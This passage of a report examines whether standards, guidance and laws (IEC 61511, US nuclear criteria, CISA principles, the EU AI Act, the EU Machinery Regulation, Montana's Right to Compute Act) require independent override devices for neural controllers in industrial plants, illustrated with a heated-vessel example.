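| Hardware guard, no neural network | Yes, for its program code | Motor | Cargo robot | No |

None of these studies tested a separate device that can overrule a neural controller, cut its power and restart it in a working plant. Google's cooling software has an automatic failover in daily use, but Gamble and Gao do not report how often it has acted or whether it has ever failed. In the experiments with a neural network in the loop, the override replaced, limited or rejected the network's commands. The experiments that included restarts used conventional controllers. The complete sequence of taking control from a neural network, cutting its power, restarting it and handing control back therefore remains untested, even on a laboratory rig.

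## What do standards and laws require?

None of the main standards and laws for AI in industrial plants requires a device that can overrule a neural controller, cut its power and restart it, but several require part of this. Process-safety standards require protection that still works when the controller fails, and most rules written for AI require that people can supervise and stop the system.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. A law binds the companies it covers, while official guidance is only advice. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, though regulators often use standards to judge good practice.

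### Separation in the safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Under IEC 61511, a plant's owner first works out how much protection each hazard needs. If a safety instrumented system has to provide some of that protection, the owner can either build the basic process control system to the same safety standard or keep the two systems separate enough that a fault in the control system cannot compromise protection. Building a neural controller to the safety standard is hardly realistic, so in practice IEC 61511 calls for separate protection.

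IEC 61511 leaves the choice of safe state to the designers, so it does not always require a power cut. It also doesn't require anyone to act on the neural controller, which could keep issuing commands after the trip. The vessel's contactor and second thermometer would therefore meet a requirement of the standard, but the fallback controller and the restart would not be required.

United States nuclear law requires plants to separate their protection systems from their control systems. Under the NRC's General Design Criterion 24, they must be separate enough that if any single control component fails, a complete protection system remains, with its own redundancy and independence. The criterion predates neural controllers by decades, but it applies regardless of what computes the control commands.

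### Standards for AI-controlled equipment

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers safety functions that contain AI, safety functions designed with AI, and safety functions without AI that protect AI-controlled equipment. An override controller belongs to the last group. The document is a technical report, which describes methods but sets no requirements, so it does not oblige plants to install an override controller.

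Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. ISO/IEC registered Part 1, "Requirements", as a new project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, and its proposed scope again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3 contains examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026. These documents could eventually give engineers an agreed way to design an override controller, but even a finished specification would be voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer required it.

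ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes from the AI to a person or another system. This applies to the handover between the neural and fallback controllers, but the document is a general framework for many kinds of AI, not a design standard for a protective device.

### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

The most specific official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The principles are voluntary. CISA wrote them with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

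The agencies advise plants to have fail-safe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise plants to set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the AI's outputs become unsafe. The vessel's switch to its fallback controller at 102 °C would follow this advice. The agencies do not ask for a separate device or a power cut, so a program on the neural controller's own computer that performed the same switch would follow it too.

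Their advice on human oversight is stricter. They say plants should limit AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decisions. That is workable at the Yokkaichi column, which is slow. On the vessel, nobody could approve a new heater command every second, so the operator would have to approve setpoints and leave the heating to a PID loop. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. This is a good reason to keep AI out of fast control loops, and an equally good reason to add automatic protection wherever a plant uses AI in them anyway.

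CISA and its partners say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". In Alhazmi's simulated plant, a language model could trigger a shutdown. That is harmless as an extra safeguard, but under this advice no plant should depend on it.

Other recommendations would help an override controller work in practice:

- Operators should be able to check the AI against alternative sensors.
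- Contracts with suppliers should state when AI features can be turned off, and give the operator control over this.
- Safety procedures should cover the AI's new ways of failing, including how to bypass or replace it.
- Staff should keep the manual skills they need when the AI is unavailable.

The agencies expect that, as plants gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. But anomaly detection, like the monitor's other extra signals, should supplement the vessel's fixed trip, not replace it.

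### Which controllers does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. An industrial controller can fall into this class if it is a safety component either in the running of critical infrastructure or of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for products, a year later than planned.

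The critical-infrastructure category covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so many industrial plants fall outside it. A vessel that heats water for a district heating network could qualify, but the same vessel would not if it heated water for a factory's own process. A European column like the one at Yokkaichi would also fall outside the category, though its controller might qualify as a safety component of pressure equipment.

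Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Suppose the vessel supplies a heating network and its neural controller is meant to save energy. A malfunction could overheat the water, so the exception seems to make the controller high-risk even though its purpose is optimisation. The owner might reply that a malfunction endangers nobody, because a separate trip would cut the heater's power. If regulators accepted this, a plant could avoid the high-risk duties by installing independent protection. That would be a useful incentive, but the Act does not clearly provide for it, and a trip device can also fail.

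The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) describe the high-risk category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk. The draft is not binding and dates from before the amended definition took effect. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reads the draft as covering only AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, not functions aimed at optimisation.

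On that reading, the Act would cover an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, an example from AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, but not a neural controller that could start a fire. This is hard to reconcile with the exception for dangerous malfunctions. The binding text should prevail over draft guidelines, but until a regulator or court decides a case, owners of neural controllers cannot be sure whether the Act covers their systems.

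Older systems get a further exemption. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, that unit and later units of the same type and model are exempt unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If a network updates itself every night, it is debatable when the accumulated changes become significant.

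### The right to press stop

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the duties that come closest to requiring an override controller. Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

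Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require the stop button to be separate from the AI. The supplier may build the oversight measures into the AI system, specify measures for the plant to carry out, or do both. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to faults and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Neither article requires a power cut or a device that acts without human input.

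The phrase "safe state" is less protective than it sounds, because it is the AI system that must halt, and stopping the program that controls the vessel does not by itself turn off the heater.

### Machinery

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the laws under which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, so Article 14 does not directly bind makers of AI-controlled machines. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

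The Machinery Regulation's general safety rules will apply in the meantime, and they are more concrete than Article 14. Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode, and the energy supply to the actuators must usually be off after a normal stop. If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. These rules require a physical stop, but not a monitor that automatically takes control from a neural network. They would cover a robot arm or a conveyor, but not the heated vessel by itself, because machinery must have moving parts.

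### Montana's missing off-switch

As first introduced in 2025, a Montana bill would have required operators of critical infrastructure to be able to disable an AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The text introduced in the Montana Legislature (2025) also required a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI. Operators would have had to review and test the plan every year, and to consider any disruption they might cause when shutting the AI down.

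Legislators removed all of this from the enacted version. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised AI standard or framework. The operator develops the policy after deploying the AI, and the Act sets no deadline for it. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) contains the same duty.

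The old wording still causes confusion. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) lists the bill as signed on 16 April 2025 but still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

Even the reduced duty may not apply to a neural controller. The duty covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term missing from the Act's list of definitions. It also excludes AI intended for "a narrow procedural task". An owner could argue that setting a heater's power is such a task, although a command that can burst a vessel is consequential in the ordinary sense.

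The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. Restrictions that infringe the rights it recognises must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana agency that required independent overrides might therefore face a legal challenge. Preventing explosions should count as a compelling interest, but the agency would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

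The original bill would have been an improvement, mainly because of the yearly test. But it would not have guaranteed an independent override, since it would have let an operator disable the AI through the AI's own software. A "reasonable amount of time" would also have had to mean under 150 seconds on the vessel.

### How the requirements compare

| Text | Binding? | Separate protective device | Power cut | Return to human or conventional control |
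|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Where a law, regulator or contract adopts it | In practice yes, if the plant needs a safety instrumented system | Only if that is the safe state | No |
| US nuclear design criteria | Yes, for power reactors | Yes | Depends on the safe state | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Described, not required | Not required | Not required |
| CISA and partners' principles | No | No | No | Recommended |
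| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk AI | No | No | People must be able to override or stop the AI |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From January 2027 | Emergency stop on most machines | Normally, after a stop | No general duty |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | No | No | No |

### Oversight without an override

Suppose that the vessel supplies a district heating network and that its neural controller counts as high-risk. The supplier builds every oversight measure into the AI computer, as Article 14 allows:

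| What people must be able to do | How the plant provides it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system and notice problems | A screen shows the temperature and heater power | The AI computer and its only thermometer |
| Understand the output | The screen explains each command | The AI computer |
| Remain aware of the risk of over-reliance | Operators take a training course | The operators' attention |
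| Override the output | An operator types in a different heater power | The AI computer |
| Stop the system | A button on the screen sets the heater to zero and ends the program | The AI computer |

An inspector who tests each function on a normal day finds that it works. If the computer later freezes while the heater is at full power, the screen still shows 80 °C, so the operator sees nothing wrong. Even if the operator suspected a fault, pressing the button would have no effect. The regulator keeps applying the last command, and the water passes 110 °C after about 150 seconds.

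Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not expressly rule out putting the stop button, the screen and the neural network on one computer. A strict assessor might still reject this design, because oversight has to be effective and in proportion to the risk, and a stop button that freezes along with the AI is arguably neither. Other rules might also address the problem. EU pressure-equipment law requires protective devices on equipment that could exceed its limits, and IEC 61511 would call for separation if the plant needed a safety instrumented system.

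A second thermometer and a contactor would stop the heater at 106 °C even if nobody was watching. They would not satisfy Article 14 alone, because an automatic trip doesn't help an operator understand the neural controller or overrule it at 85 °C. The plant needs the operator's controls to comply with the law, and the separate trip to stay safe if the computer freezes. A physical stop button wired into the contactor's circuit would serve both purposes.
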